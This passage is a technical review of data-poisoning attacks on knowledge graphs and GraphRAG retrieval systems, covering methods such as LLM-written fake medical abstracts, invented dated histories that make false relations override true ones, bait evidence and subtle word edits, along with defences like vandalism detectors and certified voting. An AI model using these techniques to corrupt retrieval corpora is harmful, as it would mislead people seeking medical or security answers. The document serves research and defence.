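Researchers who attack embeddings usually measure how far a fact drops in a ranking. Most users of a knowledge graph see an answer instead, such as the drug for a disease or the remedy for a piece of malware. Before a planted falsehood can change that answer, software has to extract it from a text, the system has to retrieve it for the right question, and a model has to base its answer on it rather than on the true facts around it. The attack can fail at any of these stages, but an attacker can prepare for each one.

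### False facts and bait evidence

A security analyst might ask how to stop the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package for small devices, and launches denial-of-service attacks. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that answer such questions with embeddings. For the vectors of both BusyBox and the attack type, a trained function estimates where the matching malware should lie in the vector space. The system combines the two estimates and uses the result to estimate where the remedy should lie. It then returns the entity closest to that point.

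Their attack, ROAR, aims to make the system return a chosen answer to every question that contains a certain pattern, such as a vulnerability in Google Chrome. The attacker knows 50% to 70% of the graph's facts and the type of embedding, but not the trained model, and therefore trains a substitute. Let $\psi(q)$ be the point that the substitute computes for a question $q$, $\mathbf{a}^*$ the vector of the chosen answer and $\mathbf{a}_q$ that of the correct one. With Δ for a distance, the attacker minimises

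$$\operatorname*{average}_{q\ \text{with pattern}} \Delta\big(\psi(q),\mathbf{a}^*\big) + \lambda \operatorname*{average}_{\text{other } q} \Delta\big(\psi(q),\mathbf{a}_q\big)$$

The second term keeps the answers to other questions intact. The result shows where the vectors of entities near the pattern should move, and the attacker then looks for facts that would move them there. Unlike Pezeshkpour and colleagues' attack, ROAR adds only kinds of facts that already occur in the graph.

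The attacker can also influence the question. A malware writer can't edit an analyst's query, but can add a behaviour to the malware that the analyst then includes in the query as another condition. To choose this bait evidence, the attacker starts from the remedy they want the system to return and works backwards through the graph to the behaviours of other malware with that remedy.

The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the top five. The older attack is the better of two link-prediction attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted to the task.

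| Attacker's answer in the top five (%) | No attack | Older attack | False facts | Bait evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: vulnerability | 5 | 12 | 55 | 63 | 71 |
| Security: remedy | 4 | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 |
| Medicine: diagnosis | 2 | 22 | 37 | 42 | 52 |
| Medicine: treatment | 10 | 36 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Freebase | 0 | 13 | 62 | 73 | 88 |
| WordNet | 0 | 25 | 50 | 85 | 86 |

Bait evidence had more effect than false facts in every case, probably because the attacker can tailor it to each question. The 97% is less alarming than it looks because the attacker was promoting throat lozenges, a plausible answer, for questions that mention a sore throat. The MRR of 0.71 also means that the lozenges ranked first for only about 45% to 65% of the questions. The Freebase result is more striking because the attacker's answer to questions involving the degree of Doctor of Medicine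 was *The Communist Manifesto*.

In a second test, the attack aimed to produce any wrong answer. The combined attack reduced the share of questions with the correct vulnerability in the top five from 98% to 6%. For treatments, the share fell only from 78% to 45%. In both tests, accuracy on other questions dropped by at most 5 percentage points. Questions with more conditions were harder to attack because each condition separately constrains the answer. Longer chains of reasoning made the attack easier.

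Xi and colleagues tested two defences. One removes the facts that fit the trained model worst. Removing 10% of the facts lowered the share of ordinary vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five from 100% to 93%, and removing 30% lowered it to 72%. For diagnoses the share fell from 87% to 84% and then 67%, and for Freebase from 70% to 66% and then 48%. Raising the proportion removed from 10% to 30% reduced the success of false facts about vulnerabilities by 23 points and ordinary accuracy by 21 points. The filter scores facts with the same formula the attacker uses to choose them, so planted facts may fit better than many genuine ones. The combined attack was less sensitive to the filter.

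The other defence is adversarial training on questions paired with bait evidence and the correct answer. It weakened attacks that promote a chosen answer, especially when the training questions contained more bait than the attacker used. It helped much less against attacks that seek any wrong answer, and it can't stop an attacker who only plants facts.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

ROAR's attacker adds facts directly to the graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues instead started with a fabricated scientific abstract. They used software to extract relations from 3,818,528 medical papers and built a graph that covers 38,080 genes, 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. An embedding model then ranks all drugs by their relevance to a disease.

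In the first test, which covered only the ranking, adding a single link between a drug and a disease raised the share of drugs in the top ten for that disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share in first place from 0.3% to 48.2%. This is the simplest possible attack, since the planted link is itself the conclusion the attacker wants the model to reach. The filtered ranking used in link-prediction tests would ignore such a link. ConvE, whose entities share most of their parameters, was affected less than DistMult and ComplEx.

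Promoting a drug for all diseases at once took more links, and the effect levelled off after about ten. Some diseases act as hubs that pass the influence on to many others. Of the ten drugs that gained most, four reached the overall top ten with only four links.

Yang and colleagues next tested the extraction step with 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link. For each pair, they took a random real abstract and replaced its drug and disease names with those of the pair. Each of four extraction programs linked at least 30% of the pairs. When the researchers also randomly replaced 60% of the words, which should defeat a plagiarism check, the programs still linked at least 20%.

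Such abstracts are gibberish, so the full attack, Scorpius, uses ChatGPT to write a readable one. Scorpius first chooses which link to plant by weighing the link's effect against the risk of detection. The best choice isn't always the direct link between drug and disease. After ChatGPT writes the abstract, BioBART, a biomedical language model, rewrites it, which strengthens the effect and makes the text look less like ChatGPT's. One abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. These drugs already looked somewhat relevant, since the top 1,000 are the top 6% of all drugs. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 64.3% from the single-link test.

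A classifier that removes suspicious links greatly reduced the drugs' gains at its strictest setting, but the gains remained large at the low and medium settings. A stricter threshold also removes more links, some of which will be genuine. Using GPT-4 to detect fabricated papers worked less well, as 78.2% of them passed even its strict check.

Scorpius was more effective on a graph built from bioRxiv preprints than on one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Larger graphs and graphs with more types of entity were more resistant, although the attack still worked on a graph with 120,000 entities of ten types if the filter was lenient. Rare and new drugs, which appear in few facts, were easiest to promote. Sparsely connected entities were also the easiest to shift in WordNet.

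### How GraphRAG turns texts into answers

Scorpius targets a graph of vectors, whereas GraphRAG stores entities and relations as text and uses a language model to read and write at almost every stage. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases.

During indexing, the system cuts the documents into chunks, and the language model lists and briefly describes the entities and relations in each chunk. The system merges these lists into one graph, groups closely connected entities into communities and has the model summarise each community.

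When a user asks about particular entities, the system runs a local search. It selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question and ranks the relations attached to them. Relations between two selected entities come first, and relations whose entities have more links rank higher. The system adds passages from the original documents and summaries of the communities that contain the most selected entities. The language model then writes an answer from this material. For broad questions, a global search relies on the community summaries.

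PoisonedRAG attacks ordinary retrieval systems, which give a language model raw passages, by planting short passages that repeat a question and state a wrong answer. GraphRAG's indexing and retrieval steps disrupt this attack. During indexing, the language model may omit the false statement, or record the true one instead if both occur in the same chunk. A falsehood that enters the graph often involves an entity with few links, which ranks low in retrieval. On security questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 97.4% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 68.4% with GraphRAG.

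### One falsehood, many answers

Liang and colleagues' attack, GRAGPoison, exploits relations that different questions share. For example, how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both depend on which technique it uses, so a false statement about the technique can corrupt both answers.

The attacker can't see the graph or the documents. The attack starts with relation selection, in which a language model breaks each target question into steps and predicts which relations the question depends on. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside and repeats. Suppose relation A occurs in questions 1, 2 and 3, relation B in 3 and 4, and relation C in 4 and 5. The attacker picks A and then C, so two falsehoods cover all five questions.

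Relation injection links the subject of an existing fact to a different object of the same kind, such as another technique. To keep the system from rejecting this as a contradiction, the planted text presents the falsehood as a later change that replaced the old fact, and includes dates and a reason for the change. Omitting the dates lowered the attack's success rate the most, by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 11.6 points for omitting the reason and 7.0 for omitting the statement that the old fact no longer holds.

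The last step, relation enhancement, makes the false object look important. The attacker invents supporting relations that connect the false object and the original subject to further entities, five by default. The false object then has more links and sits in a community with more of the selected entities, so both parts of the retrieval favour it. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40–60%.

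Liang and colleagues tested about 300 questions in each of four fields. LightRAG is a lighter variant of GraphRAG.

| Attack success (%) | General knowledge | Geography | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, ordinary retrieval | 88.4 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 97.4 |
| PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | 57.6 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| PoisonedRAG, LightRAG | 59.6 | 61.9 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| GRAGPoison, GraphRAG | 89.2 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 96.4 |
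| GRAGPoison, LightRAG | 89.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 94.7 |

The highest rate was 98.4%, on security questions with another light variant. Each planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions, and the attack needed 68% to 84% as much text per question as PoisonedRAG.

All these figures count any wrong answer as a success. If a system gets 30% of the questions wrong without an attack, an attack that does nothing will score 30%, so the rates mean little without the system's ordinary error rate. Liang and colleagues report a "clean accuracy" of 100%, but this means that answers to other questions stayed the same, whether or not they were right, so it doesn't give the ordinary error rate.

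Testing a version of GRAGPoison that aims for one particular wrong answer should avoid counting ordinary mistakes as successes, since a system will rarely give that answer by accident. This version succeeded 73.8% to 95.0% of the time. But PoisonedRAG's rates in this test are identical to its rates in the first one in all four fields. That would require the system to have made no ordinary mistakes, so the two tests may have used the same criteria. The planted relation appeared in the system's reasoning for 91.9% of the general-knowledge questions, which is better evidence of the attack's effect.

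### Inventing a history for the falsehood

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, retested GRAGPoison and extended its use of dates. Their attacker first asks the system the target question and notes the facts in its answer. A language model then invents a series of events through which those facts gradually turned into the falsehood, and adds an earlier background. The planted text, typically about 100 words long, also contains true facts, so it attaches to the part of the graph that the question will retrieve. When attacking several related questions, the attacker also invents links between the central entities of the planted texts.

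This study counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the system had given the answer the attacker wanted. It also reported the success rate for questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, which excludes ordinary errors. The table gives these rates, averaged over a set of stories, a set of medical texts and MuSiQue, from which Liang and colleagues took their general-knowledge questions. CorruptRAG refines PoisonedRAG, and HippoRAG 2 is a third graph-based system.

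| Success on questions answered correctly before (%) | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.3 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 31.5 | 52.1 | 48.6 | 63.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 8.3 | 18.7 | 9.2 | 27.1 |
| LightRAG, local search | 30.7 | 49.9 | 47.2 | 60.6 |
| LightRAG, global search | 22.9 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 58.8 |

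GRAGPoison succeeded 77.8% of the time on MuSiQue with local search, so ordinary errors can't explain most of its earlier success there. But it succeeded only 29.4% of the time on the medical texts. Its effect seems to depend heavily on the questions, and possibly on how many relations they share.

Every attack did worse on the graph-based systems than on ordinary retrieval. Global search was the hardest target, because a short text can hardly change the summary of a whole community. KEPo succeeded on only 7% of the MuSiQue questions in GraphRAG's global search. Linking the texts planted for several questions added at most about 2 points to the averages in the table.

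The invented history accounts for much of KEPo's advantage. Without it, the success rate on the stories with LightRAG's local search fell from 63.3% to 36.6%, counting all questions. The rate barely changed with the model that writes the answers, ranging from 62.9% to 64.0% across four models.

### Changing a few words

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces two attacks in which the attacker edits an existing source, such as a Wikipedia article, and doesn't need to add any text.

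The targeted attack changes the answer to one question. The attacker looks for a community in which the question's main entity is central and whose summary is short, using the score

$$V = \frac{(1+D)(1+C)}{\log(1+\text{length of the summary})}$$

$D$ is the entity's degree and $C$ is its centrality, measured by shortest paths. The attacker then ranks the passages about that entity and its neighbours by their importance in the graph, their similarity to the question and their tone. A language model rewrites the highest-ranked passages. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one rewritten passage, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the graph, but the method needs a graph, so the attacker would have to build a copy from the same texts.

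On *The Little Prince*, the attack succeeded on 93.1% of the questions, compared with 71.5% for PoisonedRAG. Results were similar on two Wikipedia articles about financial crises. The abstract mentions 48 changed words out of 94,496, but 48 is the minimum, and the average for that book was 155. The book is also so short that 94,496 is more likely its character count than its word count, in which case the attack changes a much larger share of the text.

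The universal attack tries to damage the whole graph. A system has to recognise when a name, a pronoun and a description refer to the same person, or it will create several entities instead of one, so the attacker makes such references vaguer. Changing 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, reduced accuracy only to 85% in both systems.

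The number of links in the GraphRAG graph hardly changed, but only 28% of the original links survived. The attack may not have caused all of this change, because a language model can extract a somewhat different graph each time it reads the same text. Wen and colleagues don't report how many links survive when the graph is rebuilt from the unaltered article. The tests were also small, with 20 to 30 questions per document, and with 20 questions a drop from 95% to 50% is a difference of only nine answers.

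### Defences against poisoned texts

The attackers' own papers contain most of the tests of defences for GraphRAG.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the user's question | GRAGPoison | Success down by 0 to 2.9 points |
| | KEPo | Success down by 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Letting the model use its own knowledge | GRAGPoison | Success down by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Comparing the reasoning in three answers | GRAGPoison | Stops about 10% of attacks in two fields, ineffective on security |
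| Telling the model to ignore planted commands | KEPo | Success down by 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Scanning retrieved text for commands | KEPo | Success down by 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| Flagging text that a language model finds improbable | GRAGPoison | Close to chance for text written by GPT-4o |
| | Changed words | Finds 4% to 6% of altered passages |
| Asking a language model to spot altered text | Changed words | Finds 10% to 12% of altered passages |
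| Checking for changes in meaning | Changed words, universal attack | Finds 6% of altered passages |
| Labelling sources by trustworthiness | GRAGPoison | Success down from 89.2% to 45.7% |

Most of these defences are poorly suited to the attacks. The planted texts are fluent and contain false claims, so checks for garbled text or commands are likely to miss them. Rewording a question doesn't change which entities it is about. The check for changes in meaning needs the original text, and a defender who still has it could find every altered word by comparing the two versions.

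Only the trust labels had a large effect. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to each text that rated it 5 out of 5 if it came from a clean source and 3 out of 5 if it came from a questionable one. A real owner would have to work out which texts to doubt from the history of each source, but here the model was given that information. On the other hand, some of the remaining 45.7% are probably ordinary errors, so the labels may have stopped more than half of the successful attacks.

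Defences for ordinary retrieval have done better against ordinary poisoning. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, filter the retrieved passages in up to three ways. They group the passages with a second embedding model and keep the largest group, discard passages that open by repeating the question, and use a language model to check whether a passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. On three sets of questions, the filtering reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 64–87% to 3–14%. When the attacker reworded the repeated question to get past the filter, adding the language-model check reduced the success rate from 32% to 15%.

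Bin Munir and colleagues did not design their filter for graphs, and it would probably struggle with attacks on GraphRAG such as GRAGPoison and KEPo, which don't rely on repeating the question. The language-model check also keeps a contradictory passage if there is evidence of a legitimate update, and both attacks fabricate such evidence. Liang and colleagues add that GraphRAG gives the model a mix of entities, relations, summaries and passages, so there are no separate passages to discard.

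In November, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) considered a defence built for graph retrieval. It notes that each attack on such systems has been tested with different data and a different definition of success, and it aims to compare shared-relation poisoning with planted passages under the same conditions. It also mentions a study in which systems retrieved planted triples for most of the attacked questions but used them in only about half of those answers, so high retrieval rates alone overstate the damage.

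### Rewording the question

An attack may not need false information. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) only rephrased the questions and left the graph unchanged. Their main target, GNN-RAG, identifies the entities in the question, retrieves the part of Freebase around them with personalised PageRank, uses a graph neural network to find candidate answers there, and generates the reply with a language model.

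One attack restructures the question, for instance by reversing the order of its steps or adding a condition that doesn't change the answer. The other replaces the phrase for a relation with a synonym. A language model wrote the new versions, and a query to Freebase confirmed that the correct answer was unchanged.

| Correct answers (%) | Complex questions | Simpler questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 52.9 | 74.3 |
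| Synonyms | 20.3 | 50.9 |
| Restructured | 0.7 | 0.5 |

To locate the failure, Kumar and Mishra gave the neural network the restructured question and the part of the graph retrieved for the original question. Accuracy on complex questions returned to 52.8%, so retrieval caused nearly all of the loss. The correct answer was still in 74% of the retrieved subgraphs, but according to Kumar and Mishra, PageRank had cut off the intermediate links leading to it.

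This explanation is incomplete. The retrieved subgraphs overlapped with the original ones by 88.5%, so an almost total collapse is surprising. Kumar and Mishra attribute the loss in the synonym test to the difference between subgraphs built from the correct entities and those built from entities a program identified. The original questions thus appear to have had the correct entities, while the reworded ones relied on the program. Measuring the effect of the wording alone would require running the original questions through the same program.

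Other systems were less fragile. On a graph of films, where retrieval simply collects an entity's neighbourhood, restructuring lowered GNN-RAG's score by 6.9 points. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves patterns of relations in a single step, still answered 59.2% of the restructured complex questions correctly. A system that translates questions into formal queries lost 4.5 points, but ExplaiGNN, which retrieves information in several rounds, fell from 33.9% to 9.8%.

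Kumar and Mishra also tried two repairs for GNN-RAG. The first made PageRank follow links that match the question, which raised accuracy on restructured complex questions from 0.7% to 15.0%, or to 29.8% if the system was given the correct entities. The second predicted which chain of relations should lead to the answer and passed that chain to a language model already trained to reason over graphs. This raised accuracy to 51.4% without further training.

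## Detecting false facts and training embeddings to withstand them, 2016–2026

The attacks on knowledge graphs described so far are experiments, but real vandals edit Wikidata. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song, because someone had changed one fact in Wikidata (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, 2025). Defenders can try to catch such edits before a model learns from them, or train the model so that any they miss do little harm.

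### Judging edits to Wikidata

Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, collected 82 million edits that people made to Wikidata by June 2016. Privileged editors had undone 198,147 of them with a tool meant for vandalism and similar damage, and a manual check suggested that 86% of these were vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues estimate that the collection also contains about 800,000 acts of vandalism not undone this way, four times the number of edits labelled as vandalism.

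Their 2016 detector computes 27 features of each edit's content, such as the share of capital letters or swear words, and 20 features of its context, such as the user's location and reputation. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) turns these features into a score. The detector also considers consecutive edits by one user to the same entry together, since a vandal often makes several in a row.

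All five entries in the WSDM Cup competition built on this detector. They had to score 10.4 million edits in the order the edits arrived. The winner, Buffaloberry, used a different kind of decision-tree model and some new features. Heindorf and colleagues rebuilt ORES, the system the Wikimedia Foundation was using, for the comparison.

The upper half of the table gives the probability that a random act of vandalism scores higher than a random legitimate edit (ROC). The lower half gives the area under the precision–recall curve (PR), which is roughly the share of flagged edits that are vandalism, averaged over all levels of strictness.

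| | All edits | Names and descriptions | Facts and links | Unregistered users | Registered users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ROC* | | | | | |
| Buffaloberry | 0.947 | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.820 |
| 2016 detector | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.900 | 0.943 | 0.767 |
| ORES | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.836 | 0.897 | 0.627 |
| *PR* | | | | | |
| Buffaloberry | 0.458 | 0.634 | 0.364 | 0.613 | 0.053 |
| 2016 detector | 0.486 | 0.668 | 0.388 | 0.641 | 0.086 |
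| ORES | 0.347 | 0.448 | 0.298 | 0.481 | 0.026 |

Buffaloberry classified 99.91% of the edits correctly, but only about one edit in a thousand was vandalism, so a program that approved every edit would have been almost as accurate. The detectors were very good at finding vandalised names and descriptions, where swear words and odd capitals are signs of vandalism. They were worse at finding false facts, and worst on edits by registered users. Someone who wants to poison a knowledge graph would register an account and add plausible false facts.

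*Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes the classifier behind ORES, which relies heavily on who made the edit. Sarabadani and colleagues reported that it catches 89% of vandalism while reducing patrollers' workload by 98%. Heindorf and colleagues got lower results for ORES. They attribute the difference partly to the 2017 paper's random data split, which could put edits from the same session in both the training and the test data.

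ORES was still in use in 2025, when Trokhymovych and colleagues presented a successor, Graph2Text. It turns every change, including changes to facts, into a short text that a multilingual language model can score. A second classifier combines these scores with information about the user. Patrollers using Graph2Text would have to check 29% of all edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using ORES. To find 90% of the vandalism with Graph2Text, they would have to check only 9% of edits.

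In these figures, an edit counts as vandalism if another user reverted it, so a false fact that nobody noticed counts as legitimate in both training and testing. Trokhymovych and colleagues also had an experienced editor label 1,000 edits, and Graph2Text again beat ORES. But they left out 245 edits that the editor was unsure about, and these would probably include well-made false facts. They also warn that publishing the code could help vandals design edits that evade the detector, a risk they accepted so that others could check and improve it. None of these studies tested a detector against someone trying to evade it.

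Wikimedia has since begun to introduce the new kind of model. *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an entry in its task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, describes the plan to host a revert-risk model for Wikidata as an improvement on the ORES models still running. Another entry, *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, on adding revert-risk scores to Wikidata records, was closed as resolved in 2026. According to the tracker, developers have also added a stream of scores to a test environment and uploaded patches for production.

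### Giving doubtful triples less weight

Heindorf and colleagues suggested that link prediction could help detect false facts. An embedding can do this while it is still learning from the same facts. In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed a version of TransE that gives each training triple a confidence and multiplies the triple's usual loss by it, so a triple with a confidence of 0.1 moves the vectors a tenth as far in each training step as one with a confidence of 1. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo explain in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2025) that this confidence has a local part and a global part. The local part depends on how well the triple fits the current vectors. It shrinks by a constant factor each time the triple fits badly and grows by a fixed amount each time it fits well. With a factor of 0.9, ten bad fits in a row would reduce it from 1 to 0.35. The global part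 depends on other paths between the two entities. For example, a person's birthplace and the country it lies in support a claim about the person's nationality.

This works best for isolated errors, which fit badly and have no supporting paths, but an attacker can make a false fact fit and add paths to support it. MaSS, an attack published in 2023, makes a model accept a false fact by planting a chain of triples that leads from its head to its tail, using only entities of the right type for each relation. This kind of path raises global confidence. TransT, a later defence, also checks whether the types of the two entities suit the relation. It should catch errors such as a triple that gives a city as someone's gender, but MaSS is designed to pass this kind of check.

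A stricter option is to remove doubtful triples altogether. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) mention a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to find noisy triples and removes them before training. Mistakes do more harm here than with weights, because a filter that removes the one fact an answer depends on has the same effect as an attacker deleting it.

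### Random errors and chosen ones

Kapoor and colleagues measured how much random errors harm five embedding models on five graphs. In one series of tests, they replaced the head or the relation in 1% to 64% of the training examples. On four of the graphs, nearly all models clearly got worse at 32% and 64%, and a few already did at 8%. On the fifth, NELL-995-h100, the errors had little or no effect, and small amounts even improved most of the models. The researchers think the errors kept these models from overfitting. They drew new errors for each small batch of training data, so at low rates a fact corrupted in one pass would usually be intact in the next, and permanent errors might do more harm.

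In another series of experiments, they inverted the labels for some combinations of head and relation, so that every wrong answer was labelled right and the right one wrong. On the three larger graphs, changing 0.1% of the labels reduced the MRR to almost zero. This attack is much larger than it sounds, because inverting the labels for one combination in WN18RR adds more than 40,000 false facts to a graph of about 87,000 facts, and changing 0.1% adds about 3.5 million.

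A model that tolerates random errors can still be easy to attack. Betz and colleagues found that deleting the most important fact for each target in WN18RR lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.99 to 0.24. If someone instead deletes 1% of all facts at random, each target has a 99% chance of keeping its most important fact. Ignoring other effects, the expected MRR is

$$0.99\times 0.99 + 0.01\times 0.24 \approx 0.98$$

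Even if 8% of the facts disappear, it is still 0.93. Random additions also do less harm than ones an attacker chooses, because their effects partly cancel out. Ten random facts about a person pull the person's vector in different directions, while an attacker can choose ten that pull it the same way.

Despite this difference, most defences for embeddings deal with random errors. Sharma and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2024 and listed eleven methods for coping with natural noise but only one paper on defending against attacks. That defence trains the embedding on false triples from a generator network, then compares models trained on different parts of the graph around a target to look for planted triples. The count omits defences in papers mainly about attacks, such as CRIAGE's search for planted errors and the countermeasures to ROAR. Sharma and colleagues found no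 work on how well embeddings adapt when the distribution of the data changes, or on how stable they are when parts of the graph are missing.

### Noise in the vectors

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, train a model to cope with inaccurate entity vectors. They add Gaussian noise $\mathbf{n}$ to an entity's vector and use the gradient of the triple's score to estimate that noise. The training loss includes a penalty for errors in the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{n}}$:

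$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{n}-\hat{\mathbf{n}}\rVert^2$$

As a result, a small shift in the vector changes the ranking less. On FB15k-237 with strong noise, the MRR of the TuckER model rose from 0.141 to 0.286. Without noise, the method improved results by only about 0.4%.

Song and colleagues also calculate a certified radius. They add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the query's vector 1,000 times and count how often the model still ranks the correct entity first. If $p$ is a cautious lower limit for this probability and is above one half, the radius is

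$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.84$ the radius is about $\sigma$, and for $p = 0.977$ about $2\sigma$. No shift of the vector shorter than $R$ can change the majority vote over the noisy copies. Song and colleagues apply the same radius to the original model, arguing that the gap is negligible at a high confidence level. But the confidence level concerns only the estimate of $p$. A model could be right for almost every noisy vector and still be wrong for the exact one.

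Their certified accuracy is the share of queries with a certified radius above zero, so it doesn't guarantee resistance to a particular amount of noise. Denoising hardly changed this share, which stayed at 25.3% for TuckER and rose from 26.3% to 26.6% for another model, HousE.

More importantly, the radius doesn't cover poisoning. It applies only when the model is already trained and only the query's vector moves, as if someone had tampered with the stored numbers. An attacker who adds a triple before training can also change the vectors of the relation and all candidate answers, and nothing in the method limits how far they move. The distance between old and new vectors also isn't a useful measure of the damage, because training TransE twice on the same facts from different random starting values can produce very different vectors with similar rankings.

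### A vote over random subgraphs

A certificate for edited triples has to take retraining into account. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, proposes one. The owner draws 100 random subgraphs, keeping each triple with probability $p$, and trains an embedding on each. Every embedding votes for the ten entities it ranks highest, and the entity with the most votes wins. If the winner has a vote share $v$ above one half, the theorem claims that no change of up to

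$$\Delta^* = \left\lfloor\frac{\ln v-\ln(1-v)}{2\,\lvert\ln(1-p)\rvert}\right\rfloor$$

triples can alter the prediction, whatever the attacker's strategy.

A direct calculation contradicts this for added triples. Assume for now that each embedding has only one vote and that $v$ is exact. As with links added to a smoothed graph, the winner keeps its share $v$ in the subgraphs that contain none of the $\Delta$ added triples, which make up $(1-p)^\Delta$ of the total. In the worst case, it loses all the other votes, so its new share is at least

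$$v\,(1-p)^{\Delta}$$

With $v=0.99$ and $p=0.1$, the guaranteed share is 52.6% after six additions and 47.4% after seven. The published formula gives 21 additions, where the guaranteed share is 10.8%. This lower bound can't be improved without assumptions about the model. A model that switches to another answer whenever it is trained on a planted triple would match the bound exactly, and Guo's proof doesn't use any property of embeddings that would rule out such a model.

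Deletions are again easier to withstand, because a random subgraph of the original graph already lacks all $\Delta$ deleted triples with probability $(1-p)^\Delta$. Even if all the votes against the winner came from those subgraphs, its share after the deletion would be at least

$$1-\frac{1-v}{(1-p)^{\Delta}}$$

| Vote share $v$ | Share of triples kept $p$ | Published formula | Additions withstood | Deletions withstood |
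|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 21 | 6 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For every vote share above one half, the published formula gives a value, before rounding, that is above the true limit for additions and below the true limit for deletions. It is therefore a valid but conservative bound for deletions, and is not valid for additions. Guo recommends keeping 70% to 90% of the triples in each subgraph. At those rates, a single added triple appears in most subgraphs, so even a unanimous winner is guaranteed at most 30% of the votes.

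The bound for deletions is still useful to an owner who suspects that the graph already contains a planted triple, because the clean graph is then the current one with that triple deleted. If an answer now has a share of 92% and $p$ is 0.7, its share would have been at least 73% without the planted triple. The owner could rule out that one planted triple decided the answer, but could not rule out that one missing triple did.

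The actual voting rule weakens both bounds. Each embedding votes for ten entities, so several can have a share above one half, and a majority doesn't guarantee first place. If $v=0.99$ and $p=0.1$ but another entity has votes from 60% of the embeddings, an attack can raise that entity's share while lowering the winner's, and the winner is safe against only three additions.

The number of subgraphs is another problem. If 99 of 100 embeddings vote for an entity, the published formula gives a radius of 1 at $p=0.7$ and 0 at $p=0.9$. If all 100 do, it gives an infinite radius, which can't be right because an attacker with unlimited edits could replace the whole graph. An entity with a true share of 97% would get all 100 votes about 5% of the time, so the owner needs a cautious lower limit for $v$, as in other forms of randomized smoothing. The thesis's appendix mentions 5 to 15 tolerable edits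 at the recommended settings, but no split vote among 100 embeddings could produce those values.

Guo reports that the vote reduced the success rate of MaSS from 92.3% to 8.7% on TransE, from 87.8% to 6.2% on RotatE and from 89.5% to 9.1% on ComplEx. One possible reason is that MaSS relies on chains of triples. At $p=0.7$, both links of a two-link chain survive in only 49% of the subgraphs. An attacker who knew this could plant two separate chains, and at least one would survive in 74% of the subgraphs. Guo's adaptive attack instead concentrated 50 changes on entities with many links, and it succeeded 11.8% to 15.2% of the time. These results are evidence that the vote helps against the attacks tested, but the theorem could not certify robustness to anywhere near 50 changes.

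To guarantee a majority after even one addition, the owner would have to keep fewer than half of the triples in each subgraph. Withstanding six additions would require keeping only about a tenth. An average entity would then have less than one fact in each subgraph of WN18RR and about four in each subgraph of FB15k-237, so few answers are likely to reach the 99% vote share that the guarantee assumes.

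## Certificates against poisoned training graphs, 2021–2026

A certificate against poisoning has to hold for every model that training on an altered graph could produce, and nobody can train them all. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) shows that one false training label can reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50% in a small social network. Researchers have tried to certify models without training every one, either by limiting how much of the training any single change can affect or by describing the training itself in equations.

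### One model for each part of the data

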